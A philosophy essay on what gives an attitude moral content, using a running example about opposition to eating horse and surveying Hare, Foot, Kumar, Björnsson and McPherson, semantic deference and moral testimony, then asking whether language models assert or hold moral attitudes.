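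People seem able to make a moral judgment without having the matching automatic reaction, or to have the reaction without making the judgment. A woman who reads an argument about squid may conclude that it is wrong to eat them. She has then judged it wrong, but it could take years for the word "calamari" to affect her the way "murder" does, if it ever does. A man who grew up thinking that gay marriage is wrong, but has since changed his mind, may still flinch at the phrase. It would be unfair to say that he still judges it wrong.

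Cusimano, Magar and Malle (2017), in *Judgment Before Emotion*, report that people access their moral evaluations faster than their feelings. This counts against the idea that people normally learn what they judge by noticing how they feel. It doesn't establish that the evaluation happens first, since a feeling may influence a person before she can report it.

Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that there are gray areas, and that on controversial questions even people without psychopathy may lack shared implicit attitudes. He can therefore accept that the woman makes a moral judgment about octopuses. His view is more plausible as a claim about a general capacity, where a person must react automatically to some central wrongs, such as murder, to count as appreciating any wrong. A child might learn what wrongness is partly through such reactions and later apply the idea to cases that don't trigger them.

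Suppose a homicide detective has read so many case files that the word "murder" no longer affects her. She still works late to catch murderers, and she would be horrified to learn that her brother was one. She plainly appreciates that murder is wrong, although a priming test might detect no automatic reaction. Sinnott-Armstrong could answer that she once had the reaction and would have it again if the victim were someone she knew. That seems right, but it means we are judging by her other responses, and the test is only one piece of evidence among many.

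We should expect this on Schwitzgebel's account, because an automatic reaction is only one of the many dispositions that make up a belief. A psychopathic prisoner who lacks that reaction is missing one of these dispositions. If he also never feels guilty, never hesitates before hurting someone and disregards his moral opinions once the parole board has left, he has few of them beyond the disposition to say the words. If he sometimes returns what he has stolen, or is indignant when a guard cheats another inmate, he is closer to Daniel.

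## What gives an attitude moral content

A person can have every disposition that goes with opposing an act without opposing it morally. Irene is firmly against eating horse. She says "It's wrong to eat horse" and means it, she winces when she sees it on a menu, and she once refused it at a dinner where refusing was awkward. She clearly has an attitude toward eating horse, but she could have it for different reasons:

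- Distaste: the thought of chewing a horse turns her stomach.
- Prudence: she believes the meat contains veterinary drugs that will make the person who eats it ill.
- Custom: people don't eat horse where she lives, and she thinks residents should respect that.
- Morality: she thinks that killing a horse for food wrongs the horse.

Disgust can be stronger than moral conviction, so the strength of Irene's opposition can't be what makes it moral. Philosophers have looked instead at how she applies her view, what the view is about, what kind of opposition it involves, and whether it has a cluster of features that psychologists can test for.

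### Universal and overriding

R. M. Hare, who described the inverted-commas use of moral words, thought that people who use such words in earnest are prescribing conduct. On this view, when Irene calls eating horse wrong, she is telling people, including herself, not to do it. But many prescriptions, such as "Keep your back straight," have nothing to do with morality. Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, summarizes Hare's view that moral prescriptions differ from others in being universal (they apply in all relevantly similar conditions) and overriding (they take priority over conflicting demands). This definition is formal because it concerns how a person applies her view and, unlike a material definition, doesn't restrict what the view is about.

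If Irene refuses to eat horse only out of respect for custom, she should not object to someone eating it in Kazakhstan, where it is common. If she is only disgusted, she might force some down to spare a kind host's feelings. If her view is universal and overriding, she condemns the Kazakh diner too, unless she can point to a relevant difference, and she refuses the horse even if that disappoints her host.

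A formal definition allows for silly moral views. Suppose a man thinks nobody should ever wear brown shoes with a black suit, and would rather miss his daughter's wedding than do it. Most of us would say he is treating a matter of taste as a moral one. Hare's definition allows us to say that, because the man does make a moral judgment, just a bad one.

But people can put things they don't regard as moral ahead of things they do. A painter may believe that he is wronging his children by leaving them, but that his work matters more. He isn't weak-willed, since he thinks that he should go, all things considered. Hare could answer that the painter doesn't really judge it wrong to leave. But the painter feels guilty, apologizes and sends money, and we would need a strong theoretical reason to deny that he thinks he has done wrong. Conversely, if the man with the shoes insists that his rule has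 nothing to do with respect, tradition or anyone's feelings, it is no longer obvious that he is making a moral judgment.

### Limits on what can be wrong

Philippa Foot raised this doubt in *Moral Beliefs* (1958), using pride as a comparison. People can be proud only of something they see as in some way their own and as some sort of achievement or advantage. If a man says he is proud of the sky, we don't know what he means until he explains some special background, such as a belief that his prayers hold it up.

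Foot thought that moral evaluation has limits of the same kind. Björnsson and McPherson discuss her example of a man who thinks it is fundamentally good to clasp one's hands three times a day in *Moral Attitudes for Non-Cognitivists*. He might prescribe this for everyone and put it ahead of everything else, and so satisfy Hare's definition. If he explains that the gesture honors a god or calms a violent temper, we can understand him as having a moral view, however odd. If he denies that it has any further effect or significance, we hesitate to say that he has made a moral judgment. Foot concluded that moral views must have some connection with human good and harm.

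By this standard, Irene's opposition is moral if she objects to what happens to the horse or to what killing horses does to people. It isn't moral if she can only say that horse meat makes her gag. But a connection with harm isn't enough. Irene also worries about veterinary drugs, and illness is a harm, but someone who avoids tainted meat for her own sake is being careful, and we wouldn't normally call her opposition moral. A material definition therefore has to say whose good or harm counts and in what way.

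Psychologists who study children's understanding of rules use a material condition of this sort. Royzman et al. (2011) explain that, according to social domain theory, people see moral wrongs as making others worse off and as wrong more or less independently of social rules. They cite an earlier experiment on two offenses that researchers usually classify as harmless, spitting at a dinner table and incest between siblings. Whether participants thought of these as moral matters depended mainly on whether they saw harm in them, not on how bad the offenses made them feel. This is roughly what we would expect from Foot's argument.

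Other findings are harder for her to explain. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) reviews a study in which poorer participants in Brazil and the United States thought it seriously wrong to clean a toilet with the national flag, even in private. In another study, children in traditional Arab villages in Israel were asked about mixed-sex bathing or calling a teacher by his first name, and they gave most of the responses people usually give to moral wrongs.

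A defender of Foot can supply a background for each case. Perhaps the flag stands for people who died for it. Björnsson and McPherson point out that people who believe in a god who punishes impurity can see one person's impure act as a danger to everyone. But the more freely we supply such backgrounds, the less the definition excludes. The hand-clasper would only have to add that unclasped hands insult the universe. A tight definition has a worse problem, because it makes moral opponents mean different things by the same words. In Kumar's example, a utilitarian and a Kantian both call solitary confinement wrong. If "wrong" meant "fails to maximize happiness" for one and "fails to respect persons" for the other, they wouldn't even be agreeing.

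I think Foot's argument works better as advice about interpretation than as a definition. When someone condemns an act and can't connect it with anything that matters to anyone, we have reason to wonder whether we have understood him, and we may later find that we hadn't asked the right question.

### A distinctively moral opposition

Expressivists can try to find the difference in the attitude, but there are many kinds of disapproval, so they have to say which attitude is the moral one. A sports fan who boos her team for playing badly disapproves of the team, but Björnsson and McPherson note that she needn't disagree with someone who thinks the players are morally blameless. They treat this as part of a wider *specification problem*, the problem of saying what distinguishes a real moral disagreement from one that only looks moral.

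Allan Gibbard proposes, very roughly, that to think an act wrong is to plan to resent anyone who does it and to feel guilty if one does it oneself. This handles Irene's case well, because if horse meat merely disgusts her, she will avoid the restaurant without resenting the customers.

David Merli showed how to object to any such proposal. A society could be much like ours, with people using "wrong" to criticize the same sorts of acts and arguing about the same hard cases, except that wrongdoers feel shame and others feel contempt for them, with little guilt or resentment. It seems we could still disagree with these people about whether eating horse is wrong, so Gibbard's account is too narrow.

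Judging an act wrong doesn't seem to require even a plan to punish it in some way. Members of a society without punishment could try to prevent wrongs by explaining to people what their acts will do to others, and they would still seem to think the acts are wrong. But an account that also included any disdain for an act or any wish to prevent it would be too broad. It would count Irene's disgust as a moral judgment, since she may look down on people who eat horse and want the restaurant to close. Defining the attitude by its origin doesn't help either. Kauppinen traces moral disapproval to imagining how informed and unbiased people would react, but a society could form the same disapproval by weighing everyone's preferences.

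Björnsson and McPherson respond by giving up the search for a single attitude. They describe a typical judgment of wrongness as having five features, which in Irene's case might look like this:

| Feature | Irene's opposition |
|---|---|
| Aversion | She would prefer that nobody ate horse |
| Personal acceptance | She stands by her verdict, and doesn't merely have a feeling that it is wrong |
| Engagement | She treats her reasons as reasons for other people and argues with those who disagree |
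| Grounds | She believes that eating horse involves deliberate harm, or crosses a line that cooperation depends on |
| Social hostility | She cools toward people who eat horse, and toward people who see nothing wrong with it |

A harsh verdict on a ballet can involve aversion, acceptance and engagement. Moral judgments differ in their grounds and in the hostility they involve. Hostility can be as mild as not doing someone a favor, or as severe as ostracism and violence.

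Björnsson and McPherson think these features go together because moral judgment helps people cooperate. Hostility discourages people from harming others or breaking shared rules, and when many people are hostile to the same acts, no one has to enforce the rules alone. Guilt also helps because a guilty person shows that she already feels some pressure to behave better, so others can be less hostile.

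People who lack some of the features can still count as making moral judgments. Treating them as parties to a moral discussion is useful because the discussion may bring their views and reactions closer to everyone else's. The theory predicts that our verdicts will become unstable as people get further from the typical case. Björnsson and McPherson give the example of a group that thinks harming people is wrong only if the victims belong to a religious elite. We may waver between saying that the group has a terrible moral view and that it has no moral view, only an ideal about the elite.

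Someone who feels no aversion or hostility at all seems beyond the reach of moral discussion, so usefulness doesn't explain why we sometimes credit her with moral judgments. To explain this, Björnsson and McPherson compare moral judgments to things we classify by their function. A car that doesn't have its steering wheel yet is still a car, and so is a wrecked one. An artificial heart is a heart of sorts because someone made it to do a heart's job. Similarly, a child may be learning to make moral judgments before she cares about them, and a depressed person may go on making them after he has stopped caring. Psychopaths resemble the artificial heart because they take part in moral talk and imitate enough of real moral judgment. Björnsson and McPherson are least certain about this last comparison.

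The main objection to Björnsson and McPherson's account is that it explains why *we* count a state as a moral judgment, which may not be what makes it one. Parents often argue with a two-year-old about sharing as though he had views on fairness, because that is how he will come to have some, but it doesn't follow that he has them already. Björnsson and McPherson can answer that we respond to the kind of state a person is in and whether moral discussion tends to change states of that kind, not to whether talking to that particular person will help. This only partly answers the objection. They also accept that some states count as judgments of wrongness because of their grounds and their sensitivity to moral reasoning, without any distinctive practical attitude. In those cases, at least, something other than the attitude makes the judgment moral.

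### Serious, general, independent of authority and objective

Kumar thinks a concept gives an attitude its moral content. He argues that even if moral judgments are partly emotional, we still need to know how a person conceives of an act when she judges it *morally* wrong rather than wrong in some other way. His answer draws on psychology. People who take the moral/conventional task tend to treat moral wrongs as serious, independent of authority, and wrong in other places and times. Separate research suggests that people also treat moral questions as objective. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley asked participants to imagine someone who disagreed with them and to say whether one of the two must be mistaken. Participants were more inclined to say yes about moral statements than about statements of social convention.

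Kumar claims only that people treat morality as more general and more objective than convention. He doesn't think they regard it as holding for every possible being. In a study by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues, participants in the United States and Singapore considered a man who kills his child because he finds the child unattractive. They were less likely to say that someone who approved of the killing must be mistaken if that person belonged to a remote warrior culture, and even less likely if the person was an alien.

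He also thinks that the four features support one another, as the traits of a biological species do. Judith Smetana told young children only that an unspecified act with a made-up name, such as "piggling," was wrong both at school and at home. The children tended to infer that it was also seriously wrong, and wrong whatever the authorities said.

A judgment with three of the features is an atypical moral judgment on Kumar's account. One with fewer is at best a borderline case. This is looser than Hare's definition, although the two are similar, and it copes better with the painter if we take "serious" at face value. He thinks that it is seriously wrong to leave his children, and leaves. (Kumar himself says that seriousness amounts to overridingness, which would bring the problem back.)

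Here is how the features might apply to Irene's possible reasons:

| Feature | Distaste | Prudence | Custom | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Perhaps | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| General | No, others may enjoy it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent of authority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Objective | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Prudential judgments have the same four features as moral judgments. If meat is poisonous, eating it is a serious mistake in any country, no authority can make it safe, and anyone who disagrees is wrong. Kumar avoids counting prudential judgments as moral by restricting his account to a social concept of morality, which concerns how people get along with each other. He thinks a person has a moral reason not to deprive someone else of food, but only a prudential reason not to deprive herself. So the four features distinguish morality from convention, but Kumar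 needs a separate condition about subject matter to distinguish it from prudence. One drawback is that a woman who thinks it would be wrong to waste her talents, even if nobody else lost anything by it, doesn't make a moral judgment in Kumar's sense, though she may well think she does.

Kumar applies his criterion to psychopathy and concludes that psychopaths have a partial capacity for moral judgment. He relies on Blair's finding that psychopathic patients had trouble separating moral from conventional wrongs, and infers that they have an incomplete grasp of the moral concept. If he is right, psychopaths don't refute motivational internalism, because they aren't clear examples of people who make moral judgments and don't care.

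This verdict avoids the circularity of the usual ones, but the evidence for it has weakened, since Aharoni and colleagues found no link between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their ability to tell the two kinds of wrong apart. Kumar also notes that research on psychopaths hasn't tested whether they regard morality as objective. He treats having the concept as necessary but not sufficient for moral judgment, so if an offender passed every part of the test, he would have the concept, but we would still have to find out whether he used it to judge anything.

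### Whether the features go together

If people regularly combined two of Kumar's features without the others, the term "moral judgment" would not name a single kind. Kelly and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had missed such combinations because they asked about little except playground offenses, even when the participants were murderers. They recruited 1,635 volunteers online and gave each a pair of scenarios, many of them about harms that adults commit. In one pair, a ship's officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, three hundred years ago in one scenario and in 2004 in the other. Many participants thought the whipping was acceptable three hundred years ago but not in 2004, so they didn't treat its wrongness as general.

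Six of the nine sets of scenarios concerned authority. These are the percentages who said that the act was OK:

| Act | When the authorities prohibit it | When they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

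Permission made a large difference to how people judged some acts. Since every participant answered both versions, at least 49 percent of those who read about the trainees must have changed their answer. But in four of the six cases, most people still said the act wasn't OK when the authorities allowed it.

The results also depend on what people thought they were condemning. A sergeant who abuses trainees against orders both hurts them and disobeys, and either might be wrong. Someone who sees nothing wrong with tough training will object only to the disobedience, and her objection will disappear if there is no order against the abuse. She has no authority-dependent moral objection to this kind of abuse, because she has no moral objection to it at all. Kumar gives a similar answer to an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley, in which a teacher tells a pupil to lie as part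 of a lesson about trust. The pupil may have a duty to do what the teacher says, but the teacher didn't create that duty by announcing it.

Kumar makes three replies to the 2007 study. People may think that whipping was always wrong to some extent, but that the need to keep order on an old ship outweighed the wrong. They may treat morality as more general than convention without treating it as universal. And the features only tend to go together, so a few cases that researchers chose because they looked exceptional can't refute that tendency. He also cites a study by Bryce Huebner and colleagues that used offenses suited to adults and found the usual pattern.

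The last of his replies seems to me the strongest, and the design of the study supports it. Each participant saw one pair of scenarios, which varied either the time and place or the authorities' position. The study therefore couldn't measure how often one person's judgment is both general and independent of authority, which is what Kumar's claim is about. Some of the effects are also small. Eleven percent of participants accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome and 7 percent accepted it in the American South, a result Kelly and colleagues call dramatic. In all but three of the scenarios, the answers depended on which version people read first, and the researchers say it isn't clear how to interpret this. The dispute has continued in *On the Morality of Harm*, where Stich, Fessler and Kelly answer criticisms from Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza.

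Disgust is a more awkward case for Kumar. Nichols (2002) found that people distinguish disgusting behavior, such as spitting at the table, from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that they distinguish moral wrongs. According to Kelly and colleagues, American children treated disgusting table manners as serious, general and independent of authority, while college students treated them as serious and independent of authority but not general. (Kumar describes the students' answers differently, as neither general nor independent of authority.) So if horse meat merely disgusts Irene, she may still say that eating it is seriously wrong whatever the law permits. An observer using Kumar's questions could mistake her distaste for a slightly unusual moral judgment. Kumar could reply that Irene's distaste is such a judgment, and that disgust has turned a matter of manners into a moral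 one for her.

Sackris and Larsen argue in *Are there "Moral" Judgments?* that attempts to say what makes moral judgments distinct have serious shortcomings, and that any definition of them as a type is likely to fail because it relies on questionable assumptions about judgment itself. If they are right, Irene judges that people shouldn't eat horse, and there is no further fact about whether her judgment belongs to a distinct moral kind. We could still ask what she objects to and what would change her mind, which may be most of what we wanted to know.

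### Borrowing a meaning

On all these accounts, whether Irene's attitudes have moral content depends on her own reasons, reactions or concepts. But people often think and talk about things they understand poorly. In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same history and sensations, in a community where "arthritis" also covers complaints of the thigh. There, the same words would express a true belief about a different condition. Burge concluded that the content of a person's thoughts can depend on how the people around him use their words.

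This is *semantic deference*, and it seems to work for moral words too. Irene's five-year-old son, Leo, says "It's wrong to eat horse" because she told him so. If we asked him what "wrong" means, he might say it is when grown-ups get cross. He couldn't pass Kumar's test on this example or give a reason that would satisfy Foot. But he means whatever his mother means by "wrong", and if she tells him that something can be wrong even when no one is cross, he will think he has learned something about wrong acts. His statement has moral content even though he understands little of it.

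We don't always credit speakers with the concepts their words usually express. Burge observes that if someone thought "orangutan" was the name of a fruit drink, we wouldn't say that he believed he had been drinking orangutans for breakfast. The newcomer to English who thinks "wrong" means "illegal" falls somewhere between this man and the man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. We might credit her with a confused belief about wrongness, or with a clear but badly worded belief about the law. It would help to know whether she says "I was mistaken about him" or "I used the wrong word" when a friend corrects her.

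Deferring to other people's meaning differs from using a word in inverted commas. If everyone in town comes to think that eating horse is fine, someone who was only reporting the town's opinion will change her report. Leo's belief isn't about the town's opinion, so if he still believes his mother, he has to think that the town is mistaken.

Deference also complicates Kumar's verdict on psychopathy. A prisoner who says that a judge could make assault acceptable might lack the concept of moral wrongness. Or he might have borrowed it, like the man with the sore thigh, and have a false belief about what makes assault wrong. The test results fit both descriptions. Kumar's criterion requires the speaker to have some grasp of the concept, so the choice between them depends on whether someone can make a moral judgment with a borrowed concept.

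### Where the community's word gets its meaning

Leo can borrow the meaning of "wrong" from his community only if the word has a moral meaning there. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who use a word to commend people and acts, much as we use "good," but apply it to violence and cruelty. Hare thought the missionary should translate the word as "good." The missionary and the cannibals then really disagree about which acts are good, even though they apply their words to very different things.

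Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this idea into an argument against Cornell realism. According to *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote 2022), Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural properties that causally regulate our use of moral terms. "Water" seems to work this way. It refers to H₂O because that is what people have been responding to when they use the word, including people who knew no chemistry. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, the lakes of a distant planet, Twin Earth, contain a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. When its inhabitants say "water," they are referring to that liquid, so they don't contradict us if they deny that water is H₂O.

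Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" and "wrong" to guide their conduct and criticize one another, just as we do, but a different property regulates their use of the words. Perhaps our use responds mainly to an act's consequences, and theirs to whether it respects certain duties. Suppose we say that it is wrong to eat horse and they say that it isn't. If "wrong" worked like "water" and referred to whatever regulates its use, the two sides would be talking about different properties and could both be right. But they seem to disagree. Horgan and Timmons concluded that the property that regulates the use of a moral word doesn't fix its meaning.

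Expressivists like this result because moral talk has the same practical role on both planets. Kumar instead explains it by saying that people who disagree about morality share the concept of something serious, general, independent of authority and objective. If Moral Twin Earth resembles us in both respects, the thought experiment can't show which explanation is right. Merli's society, with its shame and contempt, also suggests that the practical role can vary a good deal before we stop translating a word as "wrong." Kumar sympathizes with people who have no firm intuitions about distant planets, and says that Hare's cannibal example makes the same point without relying on science fiction.

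Björnsson and McPherson imagine a society that has a word for roughly the acts we call wrong, but classifies them out of curiosity and has never cared about them. They find it much less clear that these people think the acts are wrong than that a lone amoralist in our own society does. Deference would explain the difference, because the amoralist can use "wrong" with the meaning it has for neighbors who care, while the curious society has no such people to defer to. But the intuition is less widespread than they suggest, since most of Strandberg and Björklund's participants allowed that even a wholly unmotivated society could make moral judgments.

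### Taking someone's word for it

Adults take moral opinions from other people, as well as moral words. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but has recently realized that eating it raises moral questions. She asks a friend about them instead of thinking them through herself. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it because she knows the friend is reliable.

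Hills thinks that Eleanor can come to know in this way that eating meat is wrong. But she lacks moral understanding, which requires some command of the reasons. A person who understands why eating meat is wrong can explain it in her own words, draw the conclusion herself from the relevant facts, and do the same in similar cases. If someone asks Eleanor about eggs or leather, she will have to call her friend again.

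Many people are uncomfortable with Eleanor taking a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, though nobody minds if she relies on a friend for train times. Hills argues that we have good reason to work moral questions out for ourselves, because a person who acts well only on someone else's say-so isn't responding to what makes the act right. That criticism concerns how Eleanor formed her belief, and gives no reason to doubt that the belief is about wrongness. She now holds that belief herself and isn't just reporting her friend's opinion, and she may give up meat and feel guilty when she lapses.

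An examiner who wanted good reasons would fail Eleanor, who believes what she says, and pass the debater, who argued skillfully for a conclusion she didn't hold. Most people are in Eleanor's position on some question, such as whether it is wrong to invest in a certain company or to accept a certain medical treatment for a dying parent. Poor reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a statement lacks moral content, at least when the speaker has someone to rely on.

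### What an observer can tell from the words

Suppose an observer has a recording of Irene talking about horse meat and can question her, but can't see how she lives. Foot's approach is the easiest for the observer to apply, since he only has to listen for a connection with harm or something else that matters. But people who feel disgust may look for a harm to justify it.

He can also ask her Kumar's questions about whether eating horse would be wrong in Kazakhstan, whether it would be wrong if parliament encouraged it, and whether, when someone disagrees with her, one of them must be mistaken. If she is giving her own opinion, her answers are good evidence of how she thinks about eating horse. But a speaker can learn such answers just as she can learn verdicts.

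The observer can also test Hare's requirement of universality in conversation, by describing similar cases to Irene, including some in which she would lose out. It is harder to tell from conversation whether her view overrides her other concerns. She can say that she would offend her host sooner than eat horse, but the observer would have to see her at the table to know whether she would. Of Björnsson and McPherson's five features, he can observe her engagement directly, because arguing with him is a way of engaging. He can hear her grounds and whether she stands by her verdict, and he may witness some hostility, since a rebuke is a mild form of it. He has only her description of her aversion and of how she treats people who eat horse.

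If deference is enough for moral content, the observer hardly needs any of these tests. Irene speaks English and uses "wrong" in the ordinary way, so her sentence is about moral wrongness, just as the man's complaint about his thigh was about arthritis. If she believes what she says, her belief is about moral wrongness too. But the observer still has to find out whether she believes it, because a liar's sentence gets its moral content from the community in the same way.

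## Whether language models have moral attitudes

Suppose a chatbot says, as most people would, that the customer who kept the extra fifty dollars did wrong, and argues for this well. If deference is enough for moral content, its reply has moral content. But Ruth, who saw the customer leave, believes that he did wrong, and it is much less clear whether anything in the model corresponds to her belief.

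Our grammar makes it easy to assume that a language model has attitudes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France," the verb presents ChatGPT as a speaker with intentions. The review compares seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in the clouds, and calls it linguistic pareidolia. It adds that such an impression can go beyond the evidence and still be true.

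### Whether a model asserts anything

A parrot that squawks "Guilty!" isn't asserting anything, so it is neither honest nor lying. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for assertion. The speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, they are supposed to get things right), and the people the speaker deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement, since its outputs only have to be probable. Further training for correctness may fix that, but Butlin and Viebahn think the model will still fail the second.

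Williams and Bayne (2024) argue in *Chatting with Bots* that people can sanction a speaker only if they keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users notice how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to such assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn doubt that a model has interests that a bad reputation could harm. They imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after people have pressed a button enough times to report false readings. They think it still doesn't assert anything, because losing credibility isn't bad for it.

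A dying man who tells a nurse where he hid stolen money seems to be a counterexample. Nobody will check until he is dead, and he doesn't care what people think of him, but he clearly asserts something. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that people can sanction. That seems fair, but then whether a model can assert depends on whether it cares about anything, which is close to the question we started with.

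Williams and Bayne also give reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots seem to switch between informing, quoting and pretending, and we object to falsehoods in their answers but not in their stories. Chatbots defend their claims when users challenge them, and sometimes withdraw a claim.

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise. On the proxy view, a chatbot speaks on someone else's behalf, like a girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She says the words, but the request is his. Williams and Bayne object that usually nobody has the father's role. A company may have written down the values it wants its chatbot to express, but nobody there has considered the particular customer it is talking to. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, also rejects the proxy view, and concludes that either chatbots don't speak or we must broaden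 our notion of responsibility. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, proposes instead that we make believe that the chatbot is a character who makes assertions. Williams and Bayne reply that this treats chatbots like calculators.

They suggest that chatbots are *proto-asserters*, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She partly understands the word and partly grasps what answering involves. This resembles Schwitzgebel's view that Daniel is in between believing and not believing what he says. But the toddler is learning to assert, which is part of why we treat her answer as we do, and a model isn't necessarily learning to do so.

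The dispute over whether models assert doesn't settle whether they make moral judgments. People can assert what they don't believe, so a model could assert that the customer did wrong without judging that he did. Attitudes also don't require assertion, since a dog can want its dinner without asserting anything. If models don't assert, we can't infer belief from sincere words in the usual way, but we can still treat their words as evidence of what is going on inside them, as we do with a patient's skin response.

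### Speaking as a character

Developers first train a model to continue text of all kinds and then usually train it further to respond as one character, a helpful and honest assistant. The assistant condemns theft, but so does an actor playing an honest shopkeeper, and audiences don't take the actor's lines as sincere statements of his own views.

But an actor also speaks offstage, and we can compare his lines with what he says there. It isn't obvious what we would compare the assistant's statements with. If the model has no other opinions for them to misrepresent, the assistant's dispositions are the best candidates for the model's own attitudes. Training shaped those dispositions, but people also owe much of their character to adults who praised some remarks and punished others, and we don't say that they are acting. The comparison with people is weaker if the same model, given a different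 prompt, will argue just as readily in the role of an unrepentant thief. Then any attitudes seem to belong to the character, or to the model only in certain settings.

Training also undermines the obvious test of asking the model whether it really thinks the customer did wrong. On the weaker reading of sincerity, a speaker is sincere if she says what she takes her state of mind to be. Suppose a developer trains its models to reply that they have no moral opinions. A model with moral opinions might then reply this way 98 percent of the time, and a model without them 99 percent of the time. An observer who was 50 percent confident that the model has opinions should be 49.7 percent confident after hearing the reply. The denial therefore provides almost no evidence, and neither does a profession of deep conviction from a model trained to make one.

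Researchers can still ask whether models grasp what sincerity requires. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Assertion and Belief* using Moore's paradox. They gave 12 models sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," spoken by a character called Robin, and asked whether Robin made sense. Eleven were open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones but more often than contradictions, as people do. When Robin was only reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet before adding her comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning mode on and 40 with it off. For coherent sentences, the worksheet changed acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

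The models therefore seem to distinguish asserting from reading aloud. But their answers about what a speaker would say were inconsistent with their answers about what a listener should infer. Suppose Robin has evidence that the gate is closed but believes that it is open. When asked what she could say, the models had her assert only that it is open. Yet when they read that she had said "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," they inferred that she might have evidence that the gate is closed but believe that it is open. Moore's name also appeared in many of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

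That is some evidence that a model can discuss sincerity without understanding it, but a philosophy student might also answer by remembering Moore. And the study was about Robin's assertions, not the models' own.

A morally serious apology requires more than a moral judgment does. According to *Beyond Bullshit*, it takes both the linguistic agency to perform it and the moral agency to make it matter. A language model that fails to meet this standard might still make moral judgments about other people's conduct, as might a psychopathic offender.

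### The case for beliefs

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever the system that has it is made of. On this view, a system believes that the customer did wrong if it has a state that responds to the relevant facts and combines with its other states to produce suitable inferences and behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have internal representations by the standards of the main theories of representation. They leave open whether models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

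In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers encourages researchers to describe what goes on inside AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. Ideally, they would keep a running log of what a system believes, wants and thinks probable. Such a log would be very useful for studying moral judgment, but finding "keeping the money was wrong" in it wouldn't be enough to show that the system had made that judgment. The log would have to show whether the system believes this, supposes it, or represents it as something people tend to say.

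There is some evidence that language models have belief-like states. In an experiment that Williams and Bayne describe, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in the internal activity of two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. A cognitivist could extend this to morality by checking whether the same directions respond to moral statements. Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because the models learned from text in which people call moral statements true and false, whatever state of mind such statements express.

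Functionalism doesn't guarantee that language models have moral attitudes. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) thinks that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones have no mental states. She concludes this both on theories that attribute mental states by interpreting behavior and on theories that require inner representations. She submitted the thesis in January 2025, so her view of existing systems may need updating even if her theory doesn't.

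People who deploy models can sometimes avoid the question of whether the models make moral judgments. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for systems that simulate moral agency, such as the software of a self-driving bus, and assumes that they have no real moral agency. That assumption may be adequate for deploying the software, but it isn't evidence about whether the software makes moral judgments.

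### Borrowed meaning

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that what models produce has meaning only because people give it meaning. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature because people read it that way. If the number is too high, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, whereas someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has made a mistake, because her thought means something to her. Keshet thinks models are like the thermometer. They compute the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and pick one, often partly at random, without committing themselves to anything.

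Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but one can hold that models have moral attitudes without claiming that it is. He also stresses that training rewards prediction, not understanding, but this doesn't show that training can't produce understanding. Natural selection rewards reproduction, and it has produced animals that can see. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) describes an influential approach on which internal states get their content from functions that derive from a system's causal history. Training is part of a model's history, so it could supply such functions.

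The thermometer is also a poor comparison for a model's internal activity, because its reading gets its meaning from the people who look at it, while the directions that Marks and Tegmark found were affecting the model's outputs before anyone looked for them. People also borrow meanings from each other. When five-year-old Leo calls eating horse wrong, he means whatever his mother means by "wrong."

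Keshet could reply that Leo's thought still means something to him. This seems to be the main disagreement, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence for that reply unless it is a claim about consciousness. In any case, Keshet concludes that models aren't morally responsible. Leo isn't fully responsible either, yet he can already think that something is wrong.

### Whether a moral judge must be conscious

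In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but feel nothing. She argues that something without sentience can't respond to moral reasons because it can't feel moved by them.

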